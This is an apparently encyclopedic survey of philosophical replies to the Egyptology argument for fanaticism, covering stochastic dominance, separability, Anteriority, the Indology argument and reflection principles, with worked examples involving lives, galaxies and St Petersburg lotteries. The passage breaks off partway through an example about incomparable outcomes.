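# Replies to the Egyptology Argument for Fanaticism

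## The Egyptology argument for fanaticism

Fanaticism, in ethics and decision theory, is the view that for any certain finite good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite good that would be better to have at that probability. Suppose one charity will certainly save one life and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. A donor might well accept the gamble, which saves ten lives on average. The average is still ten if the chance falls to 0.1 percent and the prize rises to 10,000 lives, or if, as in the guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the chance is 10⁻²⁶ and the prize is 10²⁷ lives. Choosing the gamble in that last case means letting one person die and almost certainly saving no one. A fanatic holds that at this probability, or any lower one, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

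Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, separates two ideas in this view. The first, about how good outcomes can be, is that some outcome is always good enough to serve as the prize, so value has no ceiling. The second, about how to weigh risk, is that a minute chance of that prize is worth a real sacrifice. Critics can reject either idea. Discounting the value of future lives exponentially, as economists often do, may put a ceiling on total value. Someone who rounds very small probabilities down to zero can agree that a trillion trillion lives would be enormously valuable and still refuse to gamble on them. The distinction is not always sharp, because some theories have no scale of value apart from the one they use to weigh gambles.

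The most familiar argument for fanaticism relies on expected value theory, which ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If value has no upper limit, the theory implies fanaticism. This argument will not persuade anyone who rejects expected value theory, and some philosophers reject it precisely because it implies fanaticism. The Egyptology argument starts from weaker premises.

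### From the average view to the deniers of fanaticism

The argument takes its name from an older dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Suppose everyone who has ever lived is either a modern person or an ancient Egyptian, in equal numbers, and the modern people average 50 units of welfare. A couple could have a child who would live at 55. If the Egyptians averaged 40, the overall average is 45 and the child raises it. If they averaged 80, the overall average is 65 and the child lowers it. The couple would therefore have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a baby, which seems absurd. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to Jeff McMahan in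 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984.

The total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, escapes this objection because the Egyptians' welfare adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) and *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argue that even believers in the total view face the objection if they deny fanaticism. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson credits an earlier version of this argument to Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. That version assumed the axioms of expected utility theory, but the later versions do not.

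The problem is easiest to see in views that avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value. If flourishing civilisations in distant galaxies have already brought the world's total value close to the ceiling, then nothing anyone does on Earth can add much. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could hardly be trivial just because things went well long ago and far away. They also claim that every way of denying fanaticism has some consequence of this kind, provided that betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

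### The principles

An outcome is a complete way the world could turn out. A prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. The background is the part of the world's value that a choice cannot affect. People may know the background exactly or be uncertain about it.

*Stochastic dominance* is the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three is better than an even chance of saving one or two. Expected value theory satisfies this principle, as do many theories that permit risk aversion, and philosophers who agree on little else about risk tend to accept it.

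*Separability* is the principle that adding the same background prospect to two prospects never changes which is better. For any background prospect B, X is better than Y if and only if X + B is better than Y + B. For example, if vaccinating a village is better than digging it a well, vaccination is still better when we don't know how many people are flourishing in another galaxy.

*Simple separability* restricts this to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It covers a galaxy whose population depends on the roll of a die, but not one whose population doubles with every toss of a coin until the coin lands heads, because that population has no upper limit.

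*Background independence* is the corresponding principle for a background known with certainty: adding the same background to two prospects never changes which is better. Learning that a million more Egyptians lived happily should not reverse the choice between the vaccines and the well. The average view violates this principle, as the case of the couple shows.

### Eleven lives

Suppose that only the number of good lives matters, wherever and whenever people live them. Option S saves 1 life for certain. Option R saves 11 lives with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. There are also other lives in the background, far away and beyond anyone's influence, whose number depends on the same chance event as R. There are 0 background lives if R would save the 11 lives. Otherwise there are from 1 to 10, each number with an overall probability of 0.09.

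| | R would pay off (probability 0.1) | R would fail and the background holds *k* lives (probability 0.09 for each *k* from 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 |
| R | 11 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | *k* |
| S plus background | 1 | *k* + 1 |
| R plus background | 11 | *k* |

S adds one life to every possible background, so the totals run from 1 to 11. R raises the empty background to 11 lives and leaves the backgrounds of 1 to 10 lives unchanged, so its totals also run from 1 to 11. In both cases, one total has probability 0.1 and the other ten have probability 0.09 each. The more probable total is the worst one, 1 life, under S and the best one, 11 lives, under R.

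The chances of reaching each level follow by addition:

| Total lives of at least | S plus background | R plus background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The probability of reaching each level of value from 2 to 11 is 0.01 higher with R plus background than with S plus background, and it is not lower at any level. R plus background therefore stochastically dominates S plus background, so it is better. R still fails nine times in ten, and the world then holds one life fewer than it would have with S. This is compatible with dominance, which depends on how likely each level of value is, not on the states in which it occurs.

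Every prospect here has finitely many outcomes, so simple separability applies. Removing the background from both prospects must leave the ranking the same, so R is better than S. This argument does not require multiplying a number of lives by a probability.

### Smaller chances, larger prizes

The same construction works at any probability, which is a problem for the many people who reject fanaticism but would take a one-in-ten chance of saving eleven lives over saving one for certain. Russell proves the general result as a lemma. Let the sure option save *x* lives and let the gamble pay off with probability *p*. Pick a whole number *n* large enough that *q* = (1 − *p*)/*n* is smaller than *p*. Let the background be empty if the gamble would pay off, and otherwise hold *x*, 2*x*, 3*x* and so on up to *nx* lives, each with probability *q*. Let the gamble's prize be (*n* + 1)*x* lives.

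Both combined prospects now have the possible totals *x*, 2*x*, ..., (*n* + 1)*x*. One total has the larger probability *p* (the lowest with the sure option, the highest with the gamble), and each of the others has probability *q*. The gamble plus background is therefore more likely, by *p* − *q*, to reach any given total above the lowest. The eleven-lives case has *x* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10. If *x* stays at 1 but *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 1,000, the prize is 1,001 lives and the difference in probability is one in a million. If *p* is one in a million, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough. Since *x* can be any number of lives and *p* any probability above zero, the result is fanaticism.

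The prizes are surprisingly small. The condition that *q* is smaller than *p* holds exactly when *p*(*n* + 1) is greater than 1, meaning that the gamble saves more lives on average than the sure option. Fanaticism requires only that some prize, however vast, be large enough. In these cases, dominance and simple separability together go further and commit even people who never accepted expected value theory to its ranking.

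Russell extends the argument to goods in general by replacing the count of lives with an assumption called Compensation, that enough value in one part of the world can make up for any loss of value in another. This guarantees a series of better and better backgrounds to use in place of *x*, 2*x*, 3*x* and so on.

Someone who denies fanaticism must hold that, for some sure good and some small probability, no prize is large enough to make a gamble with that chance of winning better than the sure good. But if that person accepts stochastic dominance, the gamble becomes better given the right background uncertainty about distant lives. Which option is better then depends on lives that the choice does not affect, which is the Egyptology objection again.

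Beckstead and Thomas give another argument that reaches fanaticism by small steps. The devil offers to swap a ticket for one more year of happy life for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the chance of any further life is below one in 10²¹. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

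To block this argument without giving up transitivity, a critic has to hold that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call that position timidity, and they use the distant galaxy to argue against it. A timid theory implies, for some numbers, that *n* lives with probability *p* + *q* are no worse than *n* + *N* lives with probability *p*, even though *N* is a trillion times *n* and *q* is less than a trillionth of *p*. Suppose that *n* of those lives, which would exist with probability *p* on either option, are in another galaxy. The agent then has to decide only whether to create *n* lives with the minute probability *q*, or a trillion times as many with a probability more than a trillion times as great. The second option looks obviously better, yet on the timid theory it is not, because of what might exist in the other galaxy.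 A critic who gives up transitivity avoids the devil's chain of trades but still has to answer the eleven-lives construction, which reaches fanaticism without those trades.

### What a critic can deny

Separability is the most obvious target. Zachary Goodsell and Russell have shown that its unrestricted form contradicts stochastic dominance. Their proof doesn't rule out simple separability, which is all the eleven-lives case needs, so a defender of fanaticism can retreat to that restricted principle. The drawback is that separability was attractive because unaffected things seemed irrelevant, and that reason has nothing to do with how many outcomes a prospect has.

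Denying stochastic dominance is harder. Russell splits it into two claims. The first is that prospects that give the same probabilities to the same outcomes are equally good. The second is that one prospect is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. The eleven-lives case uses both. The outcomes of R plus background can be reshuffled among equally likely states so that they match those of S plus background everywhere except in one state of probability 0.01, where R plus background gives 11 lives and S plus background gives 1. A critic who objected to the reshuffling would need something besides the outcomes and their probabilities to make one prospect better than another. It is hard to think what that could be when only numbers of lives are at stake.

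The remaining claim is that dependence on the background is absurd. Some dependence on unaffected people is harmless. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of an egalitarian who cares about inequality within a community. When this egalitarian decides whether to create a child who would be much worse off than the neighbours, the neighbours' welfare matters. Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens have no such relation to anyone deciding now, so the example does not show that dependence on their welfare is harmless. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they object to the drastic ones that timidity leads to.

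The new objection also differs from the old one, which was that on the average view, what actually happened in Egypt can change which option is better. A person who denies fanaticism can accept background independence and so treat every known fact about Egypt as irrelevant, leaving only uncertainty about Egypt to make a difference. Wilkinson, whose own version of the argument uses a background independent of the gamble, grants that this dependence on uncertainty is less damaging but still finds it absurd enough to make fanaticism the better choice.

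In the eleven-lives case, a critic can also give a reason why the choice between R and S should depend on the background. R succeeds exactly when the distant region is empty, so it protects against the worst total, and a person who is averse to risk in the total might reasonably want R with that background and S without it. But choosing R makes nobody in the distant region better or worse off. The critic has to explain why the spread of totals across possible worlds should matter to a choice that can change only the nearby part of the total.

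## Goodsell and Russell on uncertain background populations

People who accept fanaticism have something similar to explain. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, described a case in which the better of two options depends on lives the agent cannot affect, whatever the agent thinks about tiny chances of vast goods. The case comes from an argument against a principle called *Anteriority*. According to Anteriority, two prospects are equally good overall if each possible person is equally likely to exist in either and, if they exist, equally likely in either to have a life at least as good as any given level.

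Anteriority is attractive to anyone who thinks that value depends only on how well people's lives go. If two prospects are the same for every possible person, it is hard to see what could make one of them better. The principle is compatible with the total view and with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

### Goodsell's six prospects

The case involves a starting population of any finite size and a welfare level at which adding two people would make the outcome either better or worse. It also involves two infinite lists of possible people, the *i*-people and the *j*-people, with nobody on both lists. Everyone in the table below has that welfare level.

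| Prospect | People added to the starting population |
|---|---|
| A | 2 *i*-people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on |
| B | The same as A, except that a fair coin divides each case into two equally likely halves |
| C | The same as B, except that in one half of each case there are *j*-people instead of *i*-people |
| D | Nobody in one half of each case; both the *i*-people and the *j*-people in the other half |
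| E | Nobody in one half of each case; twice as many *i*-people, and no *j*-people, in the other half |
| F | Nobody with probability 1/2, 4 *i*-people with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on |

A and B give the same outcomes the same probabilities, so they are equally good. The step from B to C replaces some people with others who are exactly as well off, which should not change the value of any outcome. The step from D to E does the same. E and F are equally good because E's chances of adding nobody (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to 1/2.

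The step from C to D requires Anteriority. The first *i*-person exists with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2 in both C and D. The third *i*-person exists only in the cases with four or more, which have probability 1/4 in both prospects. Everyone else on the two lists is also equally likely to exist in C and D, so Anteriority implies that the two prospects are equally good.

By transitivity, A and F are equally good. But they differ only in that A has a 1/2 chance of adding two people where F adds nobody, and adding two people makes the outcome either better or worse. Stochastic dominance therefore implies that A and F are not equally good. Goodsell concludes that the weakest step is the claim that C and D are equally good. Someone who preferred B to C, for example, would have to prefer certain people to others who might be exactly like them. C and D, by contrast, differ in their outcomes,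 since C always adds one group of people, while D adds either two groups or nobody.

The proof involves infinitely many possible outcomes, but each contains finitely many people. It also allows value to be bounded, since each additional person could add less and the total could approach a limit. Putting a ceiling on value therefore does not make the premises consistent.

### Jupiter, Saturn and Ramesses II

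Goodsell turns C and D into a choice called Planetary Prospects. God will toss a fair coin until it lands tails and count the tosses, *n*. God will then press either a red or a blue button at random. An agent on Jupiter must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ Jovians if God presses it. Saturn's representative has just set the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians. The two planets never interact.

If the agent on Jupiter uses the red button, exactly one planet gains people whichever button God presses. If the agent uses the blue button, either both planets gain people or neither does. The possible totals are as follows.

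| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 | Probability 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter uses red | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Jupiter uses blue | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Dominance makes red the better choice if the new lives are good and blue the better choice if they are terrible. If Saturn had used the red button, these rankings would be reversed. Yet neither choice gives any possible person a better chance of existing or of living well. Saturn's choice is also not evidence about Jupiter, since it doesn't change the probability that God will press a given button or that a given number of Jovians will exist.

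In another version, God tossed the coin and pressed the button long ago. The agent now chooses whether 2ⁿ children will come into existence if God pressed red or if God pressed blue. Ramesses II made a similar choice in ancient Egypt, and any children created as a result lived sealed off from the rest of history. The agent's choice depends on which colour Ramesses chose.

Goodsell therefore calls Parfit's Egyptology objection to the average view "indecisive". The objection assumes that facts about ancient Egypt can never be relevant to whether people should have children now. If they sometimes are, a theory isn't refuted just because it makes them relevant. But the average view may still make them relevant in the wrong way. It lets the known welfare of the Egyptians affect an ordinary decision to have a child, while Goodsell's case needs an endless range of possible populations and a single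 lottery that governs both places. Russell notes that background independence is consistent with stochastic dominance, so a critic of the average view can rely on that narrower principle.

Goodsell also considers limiting Anteriority to prospects in which only finitely many possible people have a chance of existing. The limited principle is consistent with the other premises of the proof, but it faces a problem if there is no limit to how good a life can be. Suppose only Ann and Bob exist. In one prospect, they both have welfare 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. In the other, a fair coin decides which of them has welfare 2, and the other person has 4, 8, 16 and so on with the same probabilities. Ann and Bob each face the same chances in both prospects. But total welfare is 4, 8, 16 and so on in the first prospect and 6, 10, 18 and so on in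 the second, so the second dominates if value is total welfare.

### Russell's proof

A similar construction, with two galaxies in place of Ann and Bob, refutes separability. Russell credits the underlying result to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) and its application to population ethics to Goodsell. Suppose for now that only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W is a St Petersburg lottery that creates 2ⁿ lives if a fair coin first lands heads on flip *n*. Lotteries X and Y use the same flips and an extra bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

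| | Heads, *n* = 1 | Heads, *n* = 2 | Heads, *n* = 3 | Tails, *n* = 1 | Tails, *n* = 2 | Tails, *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. W creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so it stochastically dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. In X + W, one galaxy gets X and the other gets W. Separability implies that W + W is better than X + W, since W is better than X, and that X + W is better than X + Y, since W is better than Y. But X + Y and W + W produce the same number of lives in every state, so W + W would have to be better than itself.

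This could not happen if the lotteries had finite averages. X and Y would each average one life fewer than W, so X + Y would average two fewer than W + W and could not match it in every state. A St Petersburg lottery has an infinite average, and subtracting one life from every prize leaves it infinite.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane responded by giving up the part of stochastic dominance that makes prospects equally good when they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. Russell finds this hard to believe in this case. Let X′ be a lottery that creates one fewer life than W in every state, so that W is certain to turn out better than X′. X and X′ give the same prizes with the same probabilities. They differ only in where the count of flips starts, which is with the bonus coin for X and after it for X′. Anyone who ranks them differently must think it matters morally which coins determine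 the prize.

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, describe a case similar to Goodsell's in which one option is certain to turn out better. An infinite hotel has a Red Team and a Blue Team, each divided into groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on (2 to the power *n*² in group *n*). In the game One Team Wins, one coin is flipped to pick a team, and a second coin is flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip *n*, everyone in group *n* of the chosen team gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets cake if the second coin lands heads on its first flip. If its first heads comes on flip *n* + 1, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets a cake. Every guest has the same chance of cake in either game. But One Team Wins always results in more cakes, with 2 against none if the first heads comes on the first flip, 16 against 4 if it comes on the second, and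 so on.

Hong and Russell use such cases against the principle that whatever is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. Their general result assumes, among other things, that a large enough good in one event can make up for losing a good in another event that is no more likely. It does not assume that equal probabilities make prospects equally good, so the response of Seidenfeld and colleagues might save separability without solving this related paradox.

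### Two galaxies with bounded value

Russell's proof also depends on treating lives in different galaxies as interchangeable. When the bonus coin lands heads and *n* is 1, X + Y puts one life nearby and three far away, while W + W puts two in each place. These outcomes are equally good only if moving a life from one galaxy to the other makes no difference.

The general version of the proof replaces this assumption with Compensation. In its exact form, Compensation is the claim that for any nearby good and any distant good, some single nearby good is as good as the two together, and so is some single distant good. Russell uses it to build a series of prizes, starting with nothing in either galaxy. At each step, he chooses a nearby outcome better than the last nearby prize and a distant outcome better than the last distant prize. By Compensation, there is a nearby prize and a distant prize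 that are each as good as that pair of outcomes combined, and these are the next prizes in the series. The pairs correspond to W + W, and the prizes correspond to X and Y. Stochastic dominance, separability and Compensation are therefore inconsistent, and someone who wants to keep the first two can give up Compensation.

Russell offers a simple model of such a view. One bounded utility function measures nearby value, another measures distant value, and the best prospect has the highest expected sum of the two. The model satisfies separability because the background adds the same expected amount to both options, even when the background depends on the same coin as the options. The model rejects fanaticism because the sum has an upper limit.

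Suppose, for example, that the utility of *n* lives in either galaxy is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. One life is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and any number is worth less than 1. A sure nearby life is then better than a one-in-ten chance of any number of lives in both galaxies, which is worth less than 0.2. One life in each galaxy is worth 1 in total, more than any number of lives in a single galaxy, so Compensation fails. Russell's proof also fails, because in the state just described X + Y is worth 0.5 + 0.875 = 1.375, while W + W is worth 1.5.

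The model also makes Saturn irrelevant to the agent on Jupiter. If the *i*-people are Jovians and the *j*-people are Saturnians, C and D have the same expected utility. Goodsell's chain fails at the step from D to E, which replaces Saturnians with equally happy Jovians.

This independence from distant galaxies has a serious drawback, because the value of adding a person falls sharply as the number of people nearby grows. The first person in an empty galaxy adds 0.5 to the total, while one more person in a galaxy of twenty adds less than a millionth. Beckstead and Thomas point out that their objection to dependence on unaffected lives does not require those lives to be far away. It can seem just as strange for the value of helping someone to depend on how many people nearby are already flourishing.

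Hong and Russell examine theories that deny that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. They find two main kinds. One kind discounts some people's welfare relative to others', so that giving a small good to one person can be better than giving the best possible good to infinitely many others. The other kind ranks hardly any outcomes. On the purest version, rescuing a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer's shoes get muddy, because the rescuer is slightly worse off. These results concern trade-offs between individuals, not galaxies, but a defender of the two-galaxy model faces a similar question about why it should matter where equally good lives are.

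Russell also proves, without assuming Compensation, that full separability is incompatible with fanaticism. The proof uses stochastic dominance and two modest assumptions: for anything in one galaxy there is something at least as good in the other, and for any two outcomes in one galaxy there is some outcome there at least as good as both. If fanaticism is true, then for any combination of a nearby and a distant good, an even chance of some larger combination is better than having the first combination for certain. By separability and dominance, having the larger combination's nearby part on heads and its distant part on tails is just as good as having both parts on heads. Some single nearby good is at least as good as either part, so having that good for certain is at least as good as having the original combination. By the same reasoning, some single distant good is also at least as good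 as the original combination. The earlier proof needed Compensation only to supply such goods, so the contradiction still follows. Someone who insists on unrestricted separability therefore has a reason to reject fanaticism.

### Modest and dramatic violations

If value can be moved freely between galaxies and stochastic dominance is true, then a background that is the same whatever we choose sometimes affects which option is better. Russell calls this "bizarre" but accepts it, and concludes that intuitions in favour of separability, though strong, do not deserve much trust, which weakens the case for fanaticism.

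Beckstead and Thomas can appeal to their distinction between modest and dramatic violations of separability. Russell is unsure what the distinction amounts to, but grants that separability might fail in some cases and still hold in the ones Beckstead and Thomas use. Even so, once people know that the general principle is false, they should be less confident about its instances.

The distinction cannot depend on the number of lives at stake. If we multiply every number in Russell's table by a billion, W creates a billion more lives than either X or Y at every level of probability. At least one of these improvements must still stop being an improvement when the right lottery is running in the other galaxy. Likewise, if the buttons create a billion times as many people, the choice on Jupiter determines whether there is an even chance of two billion new people or of none.

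It is better to distinguish the violations by the kind of uncertainty involved. The violations that dominance makes unavoidable arise in lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. A person who denies fanaticism has to accept violations even when the background has only two possible sizes, as in Beckstead and Thomas's galaxy, or eleven, as in the eleven-lives case. Simple separability rules out exactly these finite violations and is consistent with stochastic dominance.

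Russell asks what could support simple separability. The idea that unaffected things are irrelevant supports the full principle equally well, and it has led to a contradiction. Goodsell makes a similar point about limiting Anteriority to finitely many possible people: any argument for the limited principle that also works for the general one must contain a mistake. But Goodsell adds that plausible principles often fail in full generality without their core idea being lost. For example, rearranging an infinite sum can change its total, but nobody doubts finite addition because of this. Finite addition can be proved independently, however, while simple separability rests mainly on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions also favour the full principle, which turned out to be false. Russell leaves open whether simple separability is true.

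Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, also thinks simple separability is the wrong principle because it allows a present choice to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. A reasonable person can't give that possibility a probability of exactly zero, so real uncertainty about Egypt already involves infinitely many possible outcomes. Even someone certain that the value of everything in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000 would have to consider infinitely many values. Wilkinson therefore prefers to restrict separability to backgrounds that are independent of the options. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, agrees with the complaint and calls the finite principle "toothless in practice".

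This complaint does not undermine the derivation of fanaticism. The eleven-lives argument applies simple separability to one imaginary background, and the conclusion follows whether or not anyone faces such a background. But the complaint removes much of the advantage fanaticism was supposed to have, because a fanatic who accepts only simple separability has no guarantee that uncertainty about Egypt is irrelevant to real decisions.

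### Ranking options by the difference they make

Barrett suggests that the full principle of separability was always stronger than its motivation, which was that the part of the world a choice cannot affect seemed irrelevant. Barrett calls this part the baseline. *Baseline separability* is the principle that the ranking of two possible additions to the baseline should be the same whatever the baseline is. It applies only when the agent cannot change the background, so it does not cover every sum of prospects.

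To keep this principle, Barrett proposes applying stochastic dominance to the difference an option makes, not to the total value of the world. In Planetary Prospects, both buttons give the same chances of creating the same numbers of Jovians, so they are equally good whatever has happened on Saturn. In the eleven-lives case, an agent compares R directly with S and ignores the distant lives, so the background no longer supports R. A fanatic can accept this approach, but so can someone who ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. Barrett favours the second view and argues that separability then gives no reason to prefer fanaticism.

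This view requires giving up ordinary stochastic dominance. In the eleven-lives case, a person with this view may choose S even though R plus background dominates S plus background. Barrett accepts this consequence and acknowledges that others may find it unacceptable.

Ignoring small probabilities of making a difference also causes problems when the baseline changes. In one of Barrett's examples, an agent ignores any chance of 5 percent or less and starts with a guaranteed $1,000,000. The agent will pay a fee to swap this for a sure $50 and a 95 percent chance of the million, because it ignores the 5 percent risk of losing the million and counts only the $50 gain. The new prospect then becomes the baseline, and the agent will pay again to swap it for a sure $100 and a 90 percent chance of the million. After two swaps, the agent has accepted a 10 percent risk of losing $1,000,000 in return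 for $100, less the fees.

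## The Indology argument, Russell's objection and Wilkinson's repair

Goodsell's and Russell's contradictions rely on backgrounds that depend on the same coin tosses as the options. In 2022, Wilkinson argued for fanaticism using a background that is independent of the gamble's outcome. The example is the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that lasted from 3300 to 1300 BCE. It rivalled ancient Egypt in population and technology, but archaeologists started work on it much later, so Indologists, who study India's history and culture, probably still have a lot to discover about it.

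### How unrelated uncertainty can favour a gamble

Suppose option S saves 1 life for certain and option R saves V lives with probability 0.001. Neither stochastically dominates the other, because S is more likely to save at least one life and R is more likely to save more than one. Let B be the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, measured in good lives. B is uncertain, and negative if suffering outweighed happiness. B is also independent of R's outcome, so learning one gives no information about the other.

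Now pick any level of total value, u, and suppose that B falls short of it. S makes up the difference if B is within 1 of u. R makes it up if B is within V of u and the gamble pays off. R + B is therefore more likely than S + B to reach u if

0.001 × P(B is below u by at most V) > P(B is below u by at most 1).

In other words, B must be more than 1,000 times as likely to fall in the wide range below u as in the narrow one. If this is true for every u, R + B dominates S + B.

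The condition is hardest to meet when u is very low. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, extreme values become unlikely so quickly that if B is below some very low u, it is almost certainly only just below. S does better at such levels, so R + B does not dominate. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and falls off more slowly, by the same proportion with each step away from the peak. Its width depends on a number called its scale, s. For any u below the peak, the condition becomes

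0.001 × (1 − e^(−V/s)) > 1 − e^(−1/s),

which does not depend on u. Levels above the peak are easier. The wider the distribution, the smaller the prize R needs:

| Scale of the background (in lives) | Smallest prize at which R + B dominates |
|---|---|
| 900 | No prize is large enough |
| 1,000 | 7,602 lives |
| 2,000 | 1,386 lives |
| 10,000 | 1,054 lives |
| 100,000 | 1,006 lives |

As the background gets wider, the required prize approaches 1,000 lives, the size at which R would save as many lives on average as S. Wilkinson's own example is a Cauchy distribution, which falls off even more slowly than a Laplace distribution and has the same effect if it is wide enough.

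*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) proves the general result. If one option has a higher expected value than another and both have finitely many possible payoffs, then a wide enough independent background makes the first stochastically dominant, provided the background's tails are at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution. The proof compares two numbers. The first is the ratio of the expected gain from switching options to the expected loss, which is above 1 whenever the switch raises expected value. The second is the largest factor by which the background's probability density can change over an interval as long as the range of payoffs. Widening the background brings this factor down towards 1, and dominance follows once it is below the ratio.

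But Tarsney also proves that, for any given background, there is a probability below which no prize makes a gamble dominate a sure gain. In one of Tarsney's examples, the background has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. An option has an even chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It is better than doing nothing on average if the chance of saving the two is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 0.2523. If the prize is 2,000 lives, a chance above 0.00025 is enough for a better average, but dominance requires about 0.003, twelve times as much.

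### Research that would always reverse the verdict

Let R be a gamble that a critic of fanaticism would not rank above S, whatever the prize. With a wide enough B, R + B is better than S + B by dominance. Suppose that years of research would reveal the exact value of B. The agent would then face the same two options with a known amount added to both, and by background independence R would not be better. The agent can therefore predict that the research would overturn the present verdict whatever the value of B, yet must keep to that verdict until the research is complete. Wilkinson finds this "far more absurd than simply accepting Fanaticism".

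Russell identifies the principle behind this complaint as *negative reflection*. This is the principle that if, whatever the answer to a question, one prospect is not better than another, then it is not better before the answer is known. Russell's Theorem 5 turns the argument into a proof that stochastic dominance, background independence, negative reflection and Compensation together imply fanaticism, as long as Compensation also works downwards, so that a bad enough outcome in one place can cancel any good in another.

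This downward version matters because the argument requires backgrounds that could be arbitrarily bad. Russell describes a theory on which all lives are good and *n* lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ. Zero lives have utility −1, one life has −0.5, and no number of lives reaches 0. A 0.001 chance of any number of lives has expected utility below −0.999, so one life for certain is better. Adding *b* known lives to both options divides every expected utility by 2ᵇ, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The theory therefore satisfies dominance, negative reflection and background independence without being fanatical. But if we extend it to bad lives, utility falls to −2, −4, −8 and so on without limit, and a tiny risk of a terrible enough outcome becomes worse than any certain loss.

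### Reflection against fanaticism

Russell's main objection, Theorem 6, is that dominance and negative reflection together refute fanaticism. Take two St Petersburg lotteries that use separate coins. X creates 2, 4, 8 and so on lives, and Y has the same chances of creating 3, 5, 9 and so on, so Y dominates X. Suppose someone learns that Y has created 9 lives. On expected value theory, X is better than a guaranteed 9 lives, because its expected value is infinite. X is also better than any other result Y could have. So Y is not better than X given any of Y's results, and negative reflection implies that Y is not better than X before its result is known.

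Other fanatical theories may need prizes that grow faster. Russell starts with nothing and picks each new prize so that a 2⁻ⁿ chance of the *n*th prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist. The resulting lottery is better than any prize it could yield, and a slightly improved copy, decided by a separate coin, leads to the same contradiction.

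The premises of the Indology argument therefore imply both that fanaticism is true and that it is false. Fanatics are also in much the same position as the agent who can study the Indus Valley, because they must prefer Y to X while knowing that they would prefer X whatever they learned about Y's result. They cannot dismiss this case on the grounds that St Petersburg lotteries have infinitely many outcomes, since Laplace and Cauchy backgrounds do too. But a Laplace background, unlike a St Petersburg lottery, has a finite average, so people who deny fanaticism face a reversal in a less exotic case than fanatics do.

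Russell also gives a reason to take reflection seriously. Suppose an agent can take a gamble, decline it, or first learn how many people exist and then take the gamble only if that is at least as good as declining. Acting on more information should not be worse than declining. If taking the gamble would be at least as good as declining whatever the number is, the third policy amounts to taking the gamble, so taking it should be at least as good as declining even before the agent learns the number. This supports *positive reflection*, which replaces "not better" in the reflection principle with "at least as good". Positive reflection also contradicts fanaticism, given dominance.

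A smaller objection concerns outcomes that are hard to compare. Suppose neither a three-day hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to one does not change this. A coin toss decides between them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Swapped | Show | Hike |

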